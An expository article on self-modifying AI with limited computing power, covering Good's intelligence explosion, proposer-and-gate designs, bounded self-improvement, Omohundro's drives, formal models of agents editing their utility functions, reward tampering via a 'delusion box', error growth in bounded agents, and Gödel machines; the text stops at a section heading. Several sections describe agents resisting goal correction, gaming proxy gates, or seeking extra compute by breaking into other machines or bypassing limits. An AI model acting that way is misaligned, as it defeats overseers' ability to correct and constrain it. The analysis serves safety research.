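# Controlled self-modification of AI systems with limited computing power

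## What self-modification is and what can be limited

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes to the code, parameters, architecture or goals that determine its later behaviour. Ordinary programs do a little of this whenever they update their own settings, but research on the subject concerns systems that keep rewriting themselves to become more capable. These systems have finite hardware, time and memory. Computer scientists have asked whether such a system can still do what its designers want, and still accept their correction, after changing itself many times. They have tried to answer with mathematical proofs, working prototypes and, more recently, language models that edit their own programs.

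### Good's argument and the seed AI

The idea is older than most of the technology. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby. They educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

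Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good turned the story into an argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human. Good did not state the next step, which is that since humans designed this machine, a better designer should be able to design something better than it. The improved machine could then repeat the process, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit this condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

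The first round of improvement follows fairly well from the definition, but repeating it requires an extra premise. J. S. Hall pointed out that a mind able to build its equal need not be able to improve itself without limit, since it might go on building equals forever. The philosopher David Chalmers named the extra premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that, within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), treats this thesis as the key issue. How fast improvement would run if the thesis were true is also disputed, and much of that dispute is about hardware.

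In Good's argument, one machine builds another. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) instead describes a "seed AI", which is designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes the version that became popular, a program of minimal intelligence that rewrites its own source code, without human help, until it reasons as well as people or better. Yudkowsky, however, did not think an unintelligent core could make itself intelligent. He expected the human programmers to make nearly all the progress at first, while the AI tuned small parts of itself against simple measures they supplied. Other researchers use "seed" to mean just the small initial program from which a self-improving system is meant to grow.

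Changing oneself is hard to distinguish from building a replacement. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, observed that hardly any of the original code may be left after enough rewriting, which makes it hard to say what the "self" in self-improvement is. The word "successor" avoids this problem because it refers to whatever system exists once a change has taken effect.

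### One round of change

Suppose an email program filters spam with a file of rules. Every night a routine writes an altered copy of the file. The program tests both copies on 1,000 messages that the owner has sorted by hand and installs the altered copy if it makes fewer mistakes.

The proposer is the routine that writes the altered copy. The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate change, here the comparison on old messages. The successor is the program that runs the next morning, and a round is one night. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, find the same pattern in many current AI agents. In these agents, the candidate may be a patch to the agent's code, a rewritten prompt or a new checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model). The gate may be a suite of tests, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a model trained to score outputs).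 Any gate must eventually stop and give an answer.

Because of that requirement, the gate can only count mistakes on the 1,000 saved messages, which gives a proxy score. The owner cares about the true score, which is how well the filter will sort future mail. A rule that lists the subject lines of the old spam gets a perfect proxy score but catches no new spam. Moser and colleagues argue that the danger grows once the proposer can anticipate the gate, because it can then produce candidates that pass the gate without serving the real objective. They call a gate sound if it never accepts a non-improvement and complete if it never rejects an improvement. Either property alone is easy to achieve. For example, a gate that rejects everything is sound, but it also prevents the filter from improving.

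Most theory has concentrated on the gate. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016) objects that this skips the more important question of where good candidates come from. The objection would be much weaker with unlimited computing power, since a proposer could list every possible program up to some length and let the gate pick. Yampolskiy notes that such a brute-force search is sure to find a better program if one exists, but that no real computer could carry it out. A bounded system can try only a limited number of candidates, so the quality of its proposer determines how many real improvements reach the gate.

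### What a system can change

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, most from 2026, in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complained that the field uses "self-improvement" for very different things. A language model that rereads its draft and fixes an error improves that output, but the model itself is unchanged once the task is over, so this is not self-modification.

The shallowest lasting change is to stored memory, which holds notes, saved examples and records of what worked. The system behaves differently because it has different material to consult, but the program that consults it stays the same. The next deepest change is to the scaffold, the ordinary program around a language model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and workflow. Chen and colleagues call this the harness. It consists of text and code, so both people and the agent can read it, and the survey treats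 changes to it as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A system can change them by training on data it generated itself, and these changes are much harder to inspect than an edited prompt. Architecture is the arrangement of the parts, such as how many layers a network has or which modules pass information to which. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* makes finer divisions, with around thirty sublevels from the hardware up to the master algorithm.

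Two kinds of change have larger consequences because they affect every later round. A system may alter its improvement procedure, meaning the proposer or the gate. It may also alter its goals, and with them what counts as an improvement. If the email program is allowed to edit the owner's hand-sorted labels, it can reach a perfect score in one night by relabelling every message to match its own guesses, which makes the gate useless from then on. A bad spam rule does damage only until someone removes it, but a bad gate accepts further bad changes, and a system with altered goals may have no reason to undo them.

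Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all the papers they surveyed, the system improves against a fixed evaluator while people audit the results. They consider the safety stakes greatest when systems rewrite their own evaluators without human review, but few of the surveyed systems do this.

### Why repeated improvement is not automatically recursive

Recursive self-improvement means that the changed system is also better at making the next change. The spam filter could improve every night for years without getting better at improving itself, because the routine that writes its rules never changes.

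Yampolskiy distinguishes three grades of self-modification. In the first, software changes its own code without becoming more capable, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. In the second, software improves itself against a fixed measure, but progress slows once it has made the easy gains. The third, recursive self-improvement, is the only grade that could repeatedly replace the original algorithm with a fundamentally different one. He illustrates the slowdown in the second grade with an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. In a hypothetical case, it might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second and nothing after a few more. The compiler gets faster but still applies the same optimisations, and it soon runs out of places to apply them.

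Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2002 between the improver and the material it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays constant while the material accumulates. His example is human culture, where each discovery makes others easier but the brains that make the discoveries have hardly changed. Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that such a process could stall once a new discovery requires more knowledge than a person can acquire in a lifetime. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains feed back into the improver. Even then, the chain of improvements may be short, because one improvement may make a second possible without making a third possible.

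Extra hardware is harder to classify. Yampolskiy argues that a system that buys more memory is not improving recursively, but one that engineers a faster type of memory would be. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because a filter with twice the computing power can test twice as many candidates a night, which makes it somewhat better at finding the next change. But the extra power doesn't improve its choice of what to try, and the benefit stops when the purchases stop.

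In 2015, Yampolskiy wrote that no working recursively self-improving system existed. AI now does much of the work of building AI. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its language model Claude was writing over 80 percent of the company's merged code by May 2026, and that choosing which research problems mattered remained the bottleneck. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic wrote that recursively self-improving systems had not yet been achieved but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

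### Three senses of "bounded"

People who want to limit such systems often call for "bounded" self-improvement. The word covers several kinds of limit, and a system can have one without the others.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes three kinds of limit on a self-modifying system, using AERA, an architecture for systems that grow from a small seed. The first is the system's mission, which gives it requirements to meet and constraints to respect. The second is its architecture, because designers can prevent the system from rewriting some of its parts. One such part is the management of motivations, since a system that could rewrite it might override the designers' constraints. The third is the limited resources and knowledge of any physical system: processor time, memory, deadlines, inputs, and what it has learned so far. For the email program,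 the mission might include never deleting a message from a known contact, the protected parts would be the owner's labels and the comparison routine, and the resource limit might be one hour of computing a night.

Bas Steunebrink, who had worked on the 2013 report, gave a similar list at an AI safety workshop in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017). He kept the bounds set by tasks and by resources and knowledge, but replaced protected parts with ethics, meaning values that hold across all tasks and independently of any one of them. Designers can lock a file and later compare it with a copy to see whether it has changed. They cannot verify ethics this way, because Steunebrink describes it as something the system has to come to understand through teaching and testing. He added that the bounds may be unknown beforehand and may change over time. That suits values learned through teaching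 much better than protected parts, which designers have to choose before the system starts.

Chen and colleagues use "bounded self-refinement" to mean improvement measured against a fixed, external evaluator. A system with enormous computing power could be bounded in this other sense.

Limits on resources and knowledge also affect how good we can expect the system's decisions to be. The economist Herbert Simon's term "bounded rationality" describes choosing as well as limited knowledge, time and computing allow. Nivel and colleagues adopt the idea and expect only a "best effort" from their systems, not optimal behaviour. In an interview with Davey (2016), *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, Steunebrink says that designers cannot foresee every environment, that the agent will lack the energy, time and inputs to do the optimal thing, and that a proof of safe behaviour in a controlled setting may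 not apply outside it. Finite limits can also help, because a gate can check every candidate if the list is finite and it only has to judge what each one does within a fixed running time. Moser and colleagues prove that this restores guarantees that are impossible in the unlimited case, although the guarantees cover only the proxy score.

### Why a resource limit is not control

A controlled system stays within limits that its designers set and remains open to their correction or shutdown. A small computing budget is not enough to secure this. It restricts how much the system can do in an hour, which can limit the harm, but it doesn't restrict which things the system does. If the email program asks before it erases anything, deleting the line of code that makes it ask takes almost no computing. A tight budget can even make such accidents more likely, because the gate has to share it, and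 a gate with time for only 50 old messages will miss faults that 1,000 would have exposed.

The computing budget may also stop limiting what the system can do. Yudkowsky's 2013 report compares self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, in which Enrico Fermi's team held back the chain reaction with neutron-absorbing rods. Unlike the uranium, an agent that seeks more computing power may try to get around a limit by buying or stealing time on other machines. The agent can also do more without breaking any rule. If a rewritten version does the same work in half the time, the old budget allows twice as much work. A resource limit therefore controls a system only while it is enforced by something the system cannot rewrite or bypass, and only to the extent that designers account for gains in efficiency.

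Openness to correction is another separate property. A system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct, change or stop it and does not act to prevent them. A bounded system can largely lack this property. The system designed by Nivel and colleagues, for example, has all three of their bounds, but no outside operator can control it directly. It accepts only indirect instruction, which it evaluates using its own knowledge, much as a person would.

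Steunebrink argued that an AI's ethical values must stabilise before it becomes able to stop someone, by force or persuasion, from pressing its off-switch. He reasoned that a controller must be at least as powerful as the thing it controls, so machines much more powerful than people can only control themselves. This principle is false in general, since a small switch can stop a large motor, but it is much more plausible for an agent that would resist and can plan around the switch. Self-modification can also remove whatever makes a system accept correction, because that is part of its code, weights or goals, and a gate that measures only performance cannot detect the loss.

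## Whether a self-modifying agent keeps its goals

A system that can rewrite its goals may have good reason to leave them alone. If it judges every change by its current goals, changing those goals will usually look like a bad idea. This argument works for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, which always finds the best action and foresees the effect of every edit. It can fail for an agent that makes even small mistakes when choosing actions, as any real system will.

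### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of almost any design will share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless designers explicitly counteract them. One drive is to protect the system's goals from modification.

He explained the reasoning in a short talk in March 2008 and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A goal-seeking system can act on itself as well as on the world. If it makes its algorithms more efficient, it performs better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to edit its own software. But an edit that subtly alters its goals might make it act badly forever by the standard of its old goals. A system that can predict the effects of its actions should therefore study its own design before it edits anything. It should also state its goals explicitly, so that later versions know what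 their own edits are for.

Omohundro expected systems to state their goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Such a system picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. He relied on a theorem from economics that other agents can exploit anyone whose choices fit no utility function. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling between the three cities, wasting time and energy. Omohundro thought a self-improving system would find such faults in itself and repair them, as long as the repair did not take too many resources.

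An agent has reason to preserve its utility function, because a successor with a different one will usually achieve less of what the agent values now. A book-loving agent that acquired the goal of burning books would work against what it had wanted before. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a chess robot that resists when someone tries to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

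Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent might add revenge to its goals and reveal this to an opponent as a deterrent. It might accept new goals under duress, because a successor that keeps some of the old goals serves them better than no successor. It might have an unusual utility function that rewards it for storing a different one. And if the utility function takes up a lot of storage, the agent might delete the parts it does not expect to use. He thought this last case unlikely, but it is a more serious possibility for a system with little memory, which gains the most from the space it saves. If the system is also short of computing time, it may misjudge which parts it will need.

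The argument assumes that a system can predict how an edit will affect its later behaviour and that it scores this behaviour with its current utility function. Designers could easily build a system that violates one of these assumptions.

### A model in which every action can rewrite the agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each discrete time step, their agent sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, which is whatever it observes. Its history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that chooses the next action based on the history. The agent also has a belief, which assigns every possible next percept a probability above zero.

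A utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores after multiplying the score k steps from now by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later scores count for less. With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 at every step gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, the highest possible total is 1/(1−γ).

In this model of self-modification, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, like a move in chess. The other picks the policy that will choose the next action. In a variant of the model, the second part picks the next utility function instead, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function. An agent can remain unmodified by picking its current policy or utility function again. The agent selects a policy from a set of names, such as all computer programs. It cannot select from all policies directly, because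 a policy's outputs would then include policies, and the set of policies would have to be larger than itself.

The agent can thus change itself at every time step. Its value function, which estimates the total discounted utility that will follow an action, serves as the gate. The agent hardly needs a proposer, because it considers every named change and finds the best one at once, which no system with limited computing power could do.

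Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate the agent's power to change itself by letting it make any modification at any step. They reason that if this agent would decline to make harmful changes, so would an agent with fewer options. The inference is sound if the weaker agent only has fewer modifications to choose from, but not if it is also worse at judging them.

They also assume that neither the percepts nor the utility depends on the edit, so the agent gets no penalty just for changing its code. They prefer not to add such a penalty because some edits are useful. For example, a Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that it will benefit, might speed up a calculation and otherwise behave as before. It would be hard to write a penalty that applied to every edit except this kind.

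### The chess agent and the tempting edit

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their results with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function returns this reward. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how its value function treats the future.

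Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9 and that the agent earns an average of 0.6 a step when it tries to win and 0.1 when it moves carelessly. Playing honestly forever is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

A hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have by then. After the edit every step scores 1, so the edit gives a total of 10 and the agent makes it. Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that no policy can do better by this measure, because no utility function in the model can exceed 1 at any step. No total can therefore exceed 1/(1−γ), which the edit reaches. From then on the agent can play any moves. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive and keep receiving its false score, which could make it hard to stop. In a milder case, it becomes indifferent to being shut down.

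An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes its current policy will keep choosing its moves. A good move now is worth 6 to this agent whether or not it edits itself. By Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in one edit always have equal value for such an agent. Everitt and colleagues prove this by removing the record of edits from the history. The remaining history is the same under both policies, and the agent assumes the same moves will follow, so it calculates the same total. It therefore has no reason to make or avoid a harmful edit, and may damage itself by accident.

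Agents designed as if they were separate from the world tend to have this kind of ignorance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". Its main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and cannot itself be computed. AIXItl is a version with limits on running time and program length. A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* expected that if someone connected AIXItl's output to its own source code, it would very quickly replace itself with something useless, because it starts with no good model of self-modification.

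A realistic agent judges outcomes by its current utility function and predicts that its successor will choose the later moves. In the chess example, it can still make a good move while it types the command, which earns 0.6. Its successor then has no reason to play well and earns 0.1 a step. The total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, far below the 6 it would get by continuing to play well, so the agent doesn't change its utility function.

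| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to choose later moves | Value without the edit | Value with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Successor's | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Current | Successor's | 6 | 1.5 |

Theorem 16 extends the last result to any number of changes. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy in use at some step chooses optimally, and consider a candidate successor that would choose badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept at least a small probability, so the candidate's expected value is lower than what the first policy would achieve. The current policy therefore will not adopt the candidate, because doing so would not be optimal.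 The successor it does adopt chooses optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the value function is built from the measure of performance. The more informative result is that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, even if it breaks ties at random. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had also argued that agents will not choose to modify their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues point out that his proof establishes only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. This is also true of ignorant agents, so designers cannot use it to identify which agents are safe.

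The theorem covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A successor may contain terrible instructions for a situation that it would never allow to arise. The guarantee also depends on what the agent believes. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced a test called the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an offer of extremely high reward if the agent changes itself so that it can only ever perform some default action. If the offer is real, a utility maximiser should accept. If the agent wrongly believes the offer is real, it ends up with a very low payoff and cannot put things right, although its goals never changed.

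### Corrupting the score from outside

A realistic chess agent could still cheat without changing its utility function, by altering the chess program so that it receives a reward of 1 for every move. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out, because it covers changes to the utility function and not to the percepts the function takes as input.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled this possibility as a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Hibbard summarises their calculation for an agent that seeks reward. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step, since the reward is 1 if the box exists. Ignoring it gives at most rp + (1 − p).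 An agent that averages 0.6 from honest chess will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71. If the box exists, exploration can push p as close to 1 as necessary.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and write the agent's code as well. They conclude that under reasonable circumstances the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to preserve its own code. Once the box supplies the maximum reward, the main remaining threat to that reward is the loss of the agent's code. The only agent in their comparison that behaved as expected was one that seeks knowledge, which gains little from faked observations.

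Hibbard's remedy was to define utility by the state of the world instead of by the agent's observations. The agent learns a model of its environment and applies the utility function to the model. In one of his examples, three on-off variables follow a fixed cycle, with a 1 percent chance of a slip at each step. The agent can observe two of them and scores when it correctly guesses the third. Overwriting its observations would make it miss the slips and guess less accurately, so it leaves the observations alone. Hibbard gives two examples but no general proof. He also notes that the incentive to keep observations accurate disappears in a fully predictable environment, because an agent that has learned the model no longer needs to observe it.

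### Why a stable goal makes correction harder

The chess agent would resist a good edit to its utility function for the same reason it resists a bad one. Suppose the designers forgot to forbid the agent from winning by breaking into its opponent's computer, and now want to replace the utility function to fix this. The corrected agent would win fewer games, so its value under the old function might be 4, compared with 6 for the present agent. The present agent would give up as much as 2 units of value to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents.

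They did not prove this as a theorem. In their model, only the agent can change its code, so there is no operator to resist. But very little needs to be added to the model, since a realistic agent that can foresee an outside change to its utility function will judge the result by its current one.

The problem also affects agents whose goals are supposed to change. If the designers plan for the utility function to improve as the agent learns what people want, a realistic agent will prefer to switch the learning off, because it judges the future by its current utility function. It may also stop itself from exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. Without exploration, the agent may get stuck with false beliefs about the world.

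Omohundro's exception for duress gives the designers some leverage, since an agent that faces certain shutdown may prefer to accept new goals. But preventing the shutdown would serve its current goals better, so the threat works only as long as the designers can carry it out.

### How small mistakes grow

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model of self-modification but lets the agent choose slightly worse actions. The agent is an ε-optimizer if the expected value of its choice is always within ε of the best available. With γ = 0.9 the highest possible value is 10, so an agent with ε = 0.01 loses at most a thousandth of that.

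That sounds harmless, but successive changes can turn it into a total loss. Tětek and colleagues compare the policy in use at step t with the agent's first policy and ask how much future value the agent has lost by the change, counting from step t onwards. They prove that the expected loss is at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

To derive the bound, let δ be the loss at step t. Discounted to step 1, this loss is γ^(t−1) × δ. It cannot exceed ε because the agent was an ε-optimizer at step 1, so δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The bound has another term because an agent cannot lose more than the highest possible value.

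With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound starts at 0.01 and grows about tenfold every 22 steps. It passes 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and reaches its maximum of 10 at step 67, at which point the agent may have lost everything. The bound grows more slowly for a more patient agent. With γ = 0.99, it grows tenfold about every 229 steps and reaches its maximum, now 100, at step 918. Part of that delay occurs because 0.01 is a smaller share of 100 than of 10. If the initial error were 0.1, a thousandth of the maximum as in the first case, the bound would reach the maximum at step 689.

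Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that nearly reaches the bound. It has only two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The first policy takes the good action and hands over to another policy, which does the same. After a fixed number of handovers, every later policy takes the worthless action. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, such an agent can act perfectly for 66 steps and earn nothing from step 67. Discounted to step 1, the lost reward is 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error.

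A fixed agent that stays within ε of the best choice in every situation never loses more than ε, no matter when its loss is measured. The first policy in the example also meets this standard. If someone restarted it at step 67, it would act perfectly for another 66 steps. The damage occurs because the agent has stopped running that policy and now runs one that doesn't meet the standard. The comparison is fair only if the fixed agent meets the standard in every situation, since a fixed program that was good only when judged from step 1 could contain a timer and fail in the same way.

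The bound is an average, so it also allows rare but large losses. With the same numbers, an agent could adopt a successor that works perfectly except after one observation, which has a probability of 0.001. After that observation, the successor loses 9 of the 10 units. The expected loss is only 0.009, so an ε-optimizer could still accept the change, although a perfectly rational agent would reject it.

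None of this matters to someone who really values the future at the agent's discount rate. For that person, a collapse at step 67 is a loss of less than a hundredth of a unit today. But designers may instead discount because the distant future takes too much computation to evaluate. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) estimates that the number of operations needed to find the best action by the straightforward method grows as N × S^N × A^N, where S is the number of possible observations, A the number of possible actions and N the number of steps. Ten observations, ten actions and ten steps require on the order of 10^21 operations, and twenty steps require about 10^41. An agent with limited computing power has to neglect the far future in some way, and if it does so by discounting, it also neglects the damage its own edits will do then.

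### Errors that stay the same size

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor. For these agents, unlike those that make mistakes in choosing actions, the ability to self-modify doesn't increase the worst-case loss, and the bound on that loss is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1.

If a utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the total value it assigns to a policy is off by at most ε/(1−γ), which is 0.1 when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The agent may overrate a bad policy by this much and underrate a good one by the same amount, so it can lose at most 2ε/(1−γ) = 0.2 by choosing the bad one. Its successors optimise the same function perfectly, so they repeat the mistake without adding to it. Errors can accumulate when an agent optimises imperfectly, because it may choose a successor that optimises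 less well than it does.

This result requires the utility function to be nearly right about every possible history, so it does not cover a proxy score that matches the true score in ordinary cases but fails badly once a search finds its loopholes.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. If the agent's probabilities are off by at most ε, it loses at most 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)). For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 1.65 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, but about 99.5 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99. The actual loss can also be large. Tětek and colleagues describe a world in which the agent scores 1 per step until something goes wrong, and 0 after that. One action is safe, and the other has a 2 percent risk at each step. The agent believes that both have a 1 percent risk, so it may always take the risky one. If γ = 0.99, it then loses about two thirds of the value it could have had.

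An agent that discounts too steeply can do even worse. With γ = 0.9, the first six or seven steps contain half of the total possible value, so the agent would give up everything after them for a good start. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the agent can lose about 87 of a possible 100 units of value this way.

For an agent with all these faults, Tětek and colleagues add the separate bounds together, and only the part due to imperfect choice grows with time. They observe that designers can sometimes improve the guarantee by adjusting the discount rate. If computing power limits how far ahead the agent can plan well, its designers have to weigh the benefit of steeper discounting against its harms. Steeper discounting reduces the computation needed for planning, but it increases the loss from impatience and lets the damage from bad edits grow faster.

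### How much the worst case tells us

Tětek and colleagues calculated the worst case, since designers of a powerful system would like a guarantee. Their example is an agent whose mistakes are arranged to do the most harm, and they do not predict that real agents will deteriorate at the calculated rate. In a real system, many mistakes would be accidental, and some would cancel out. But the model caps the size of every mistake, whereas a real system might make errors that are small on average but occasionally enormous. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying random errors next, and expect exponential deterioration in a range of realistic models when nobody corrects the agent.

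The assumption that an agent can turn into anything at any moment is also unrealistic. The argument for it is that many limited changes could add up to an almost unlimited one over a long period. However, a gate that verified that every successor is still an ε-optimizer would stop the loss from growing, because an agent that is an ε-optimizer at step t loses at most ε from that point. It is much harder to determine whether a bounded gate can verify this.

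The model does not include human correction. In the constructed example, an operator could prevent the collapse completely by restoring the first policy every 60 steps. The agent would have little reason to object, because the restored policy serves the same utility function at least as well. Operators who want to repair an agent's competence may therefore meet less resistance than operators who want to change its goals. Operators would still have to notice the decline or restore the policy on a fixed schedule, and they would need a copy of the original policy that the agent could not alter.

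Tětek and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could protect itself by taking its own fallibility into account, which might make it more reluctant to make changes. But they point out that in their model, the agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors.

Finally, both models are dualistic, meaning that the agent changes itself through special actions separate from its actions in the world. A physical agent runs on hardware that is part of its environment, and Tětek and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to say which of its actions count as self-modification. In 2012, before either model appeared, Orseau and Ring proposed a measure of intelligence for such agents, whose environment computes them, can modify them, and limits them in time and space.

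### Why a limited agent seeks more computing power

An agent with too little computing power to choose well can try to get more. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014) shows how this follows from an ordinary utility function. His agent looks for the most probable program that could have produced its history, and the work grows exponentially as the history gets longer. It must also calculate the value of possible futures, which takes a lot of computation too. With limited resources, it can only approximate both. Better approximations would increase its utility, so it will choose actions that increase its computing resources. Omohundro reached the same conclusion about his chess robot, which would benefit from breaking into other computers. He added that systems that are at first too weak to act on their motives will try to gain resources until they can.

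A limited agent has trouble evaluating upgrades to its computing power, though. A realistic agent evaluates a successor by predicting what it will do, but, as Hibbard points out, a small computer cannot simulate a much larger one fast enough to keep up with the environment. So the method that makes Theorem 16 work is hardest to apply to large increases in computing power, which are the changes a limited agent has most reason to make.

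Hibbard's solution is a "self-modeling" agent, which learns the value of its past actions from its own record. For each action, it adds up the discounted utility received since then and scales the sum to estimate what an endless record would give. For example, a utility of 0.5 at three successive steps with γ = 0.9 has a discounted sum of 1.355. Dividing by 1 − 0.9^3 = 0.271 gives 5, the discounted sum of 0.5 at every step forever. The agent treats these values as further observations, learns a model that predicts them, and takes the action with the highest predicted value.

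The agent can therefore learn that more computing power tends to bring more utility, without simulating the larger machine. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose playing strength rises with search depth regularly enough that one can predict an improved program's strength before building it. *Self modeling and motivated value selection* makes the same point, that a model much too small to simulate the real world may still predict how the agent's score would change if the agent bought more hardware.

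Hibbard replaces the infinite machines of earlier theory with finite programs because, by his figures, the universe can hold no more than about 10^120 bits. This makes his agent computable in principle, unlike AIXI. But he offers no counterpart to Theorem 16, and the self-modelling agent doesn't examine what its successor will aim at. It extrapolates from experience, which works better for a faster processor than for a kind of edit it has no experience of. Hibbard also warns that a utility function calculated from an approximate model is itself approximate, and may lead to behaviour the designers did not intend.

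If more computing power is useful for almost any goal, an agent on a fixed budget has a reason to get around it. Omohundro argued in his 2008 talk that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. If it cannot edit its own code, it may build another program to run the improved version, or add a layer on top of the code and edit that layer. A limit on computing could fail in the same way if it applied only to the agent's own process, so a limit enforced from outside must also cover any other programs the agent starts.

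*Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), a set of slides, lists properties for designers to prove about a system before they run it. The program should use only specified hardware and resources, improve itself only in specified ways, and shut down reliably under specified conditions. Any computation it starts elsewhere must obey the same rules, so that it would not be able to avoid them by using a second program. Such a proof is only as reliable as its model of the machine, and the hardware of the time was hard to model formally with accuracy.

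## Rewriting code only after a proof of benefit

The losses that Tětek and colleagues calculated build up because an agent may adopt a successor that is slightly worse than it should be. Requiring a proof of benefit before every change would prevent this, as long as the proofs rested on true assumptions. Schmidhuber (2003) designed a system with this requirement in *Gödel Machines*. The system may rewrite any part of its own code, including the code that enforces the requirement, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine holds a description of its own program and can prove theorems about it.

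### The solver, the searcher and the axioms

The initial program has two parts that share the processor. The solver does the machine's ordinary work and can be any existing program, even a poor one. The searcher writes a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls the switchprog, and tries to prove that the machine should run it. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the switchprog, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher or both.

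A proof has to start from axioms, which the machine accepts without proof. The designers write six kinds. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and the reward or punishment for each input, such as a penalty when a robot bumps into something. Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. Initial-state axioms record the starting program. The fifth kind covers the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the sixth covers the utility function. Schmidhuber's standard utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from the present until the end of the machine's life.

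The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs one line at a time. They can add a line only by quoting an axiom, by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or by recording what some part of the memory contains at a given moment. These restrictions make it impossible to write an incorrect step, so a finished proof needs no further checking. The search succeeds when the last line is a "target theorem", which has the form

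u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

The time t lies slightly in the future because recognising the theorem and preparing the switch take time. If too little time is left before t, the machine carries on searching. Otherwise it waits until t and hands control to the switchprog.

### How the cost of thinking enters

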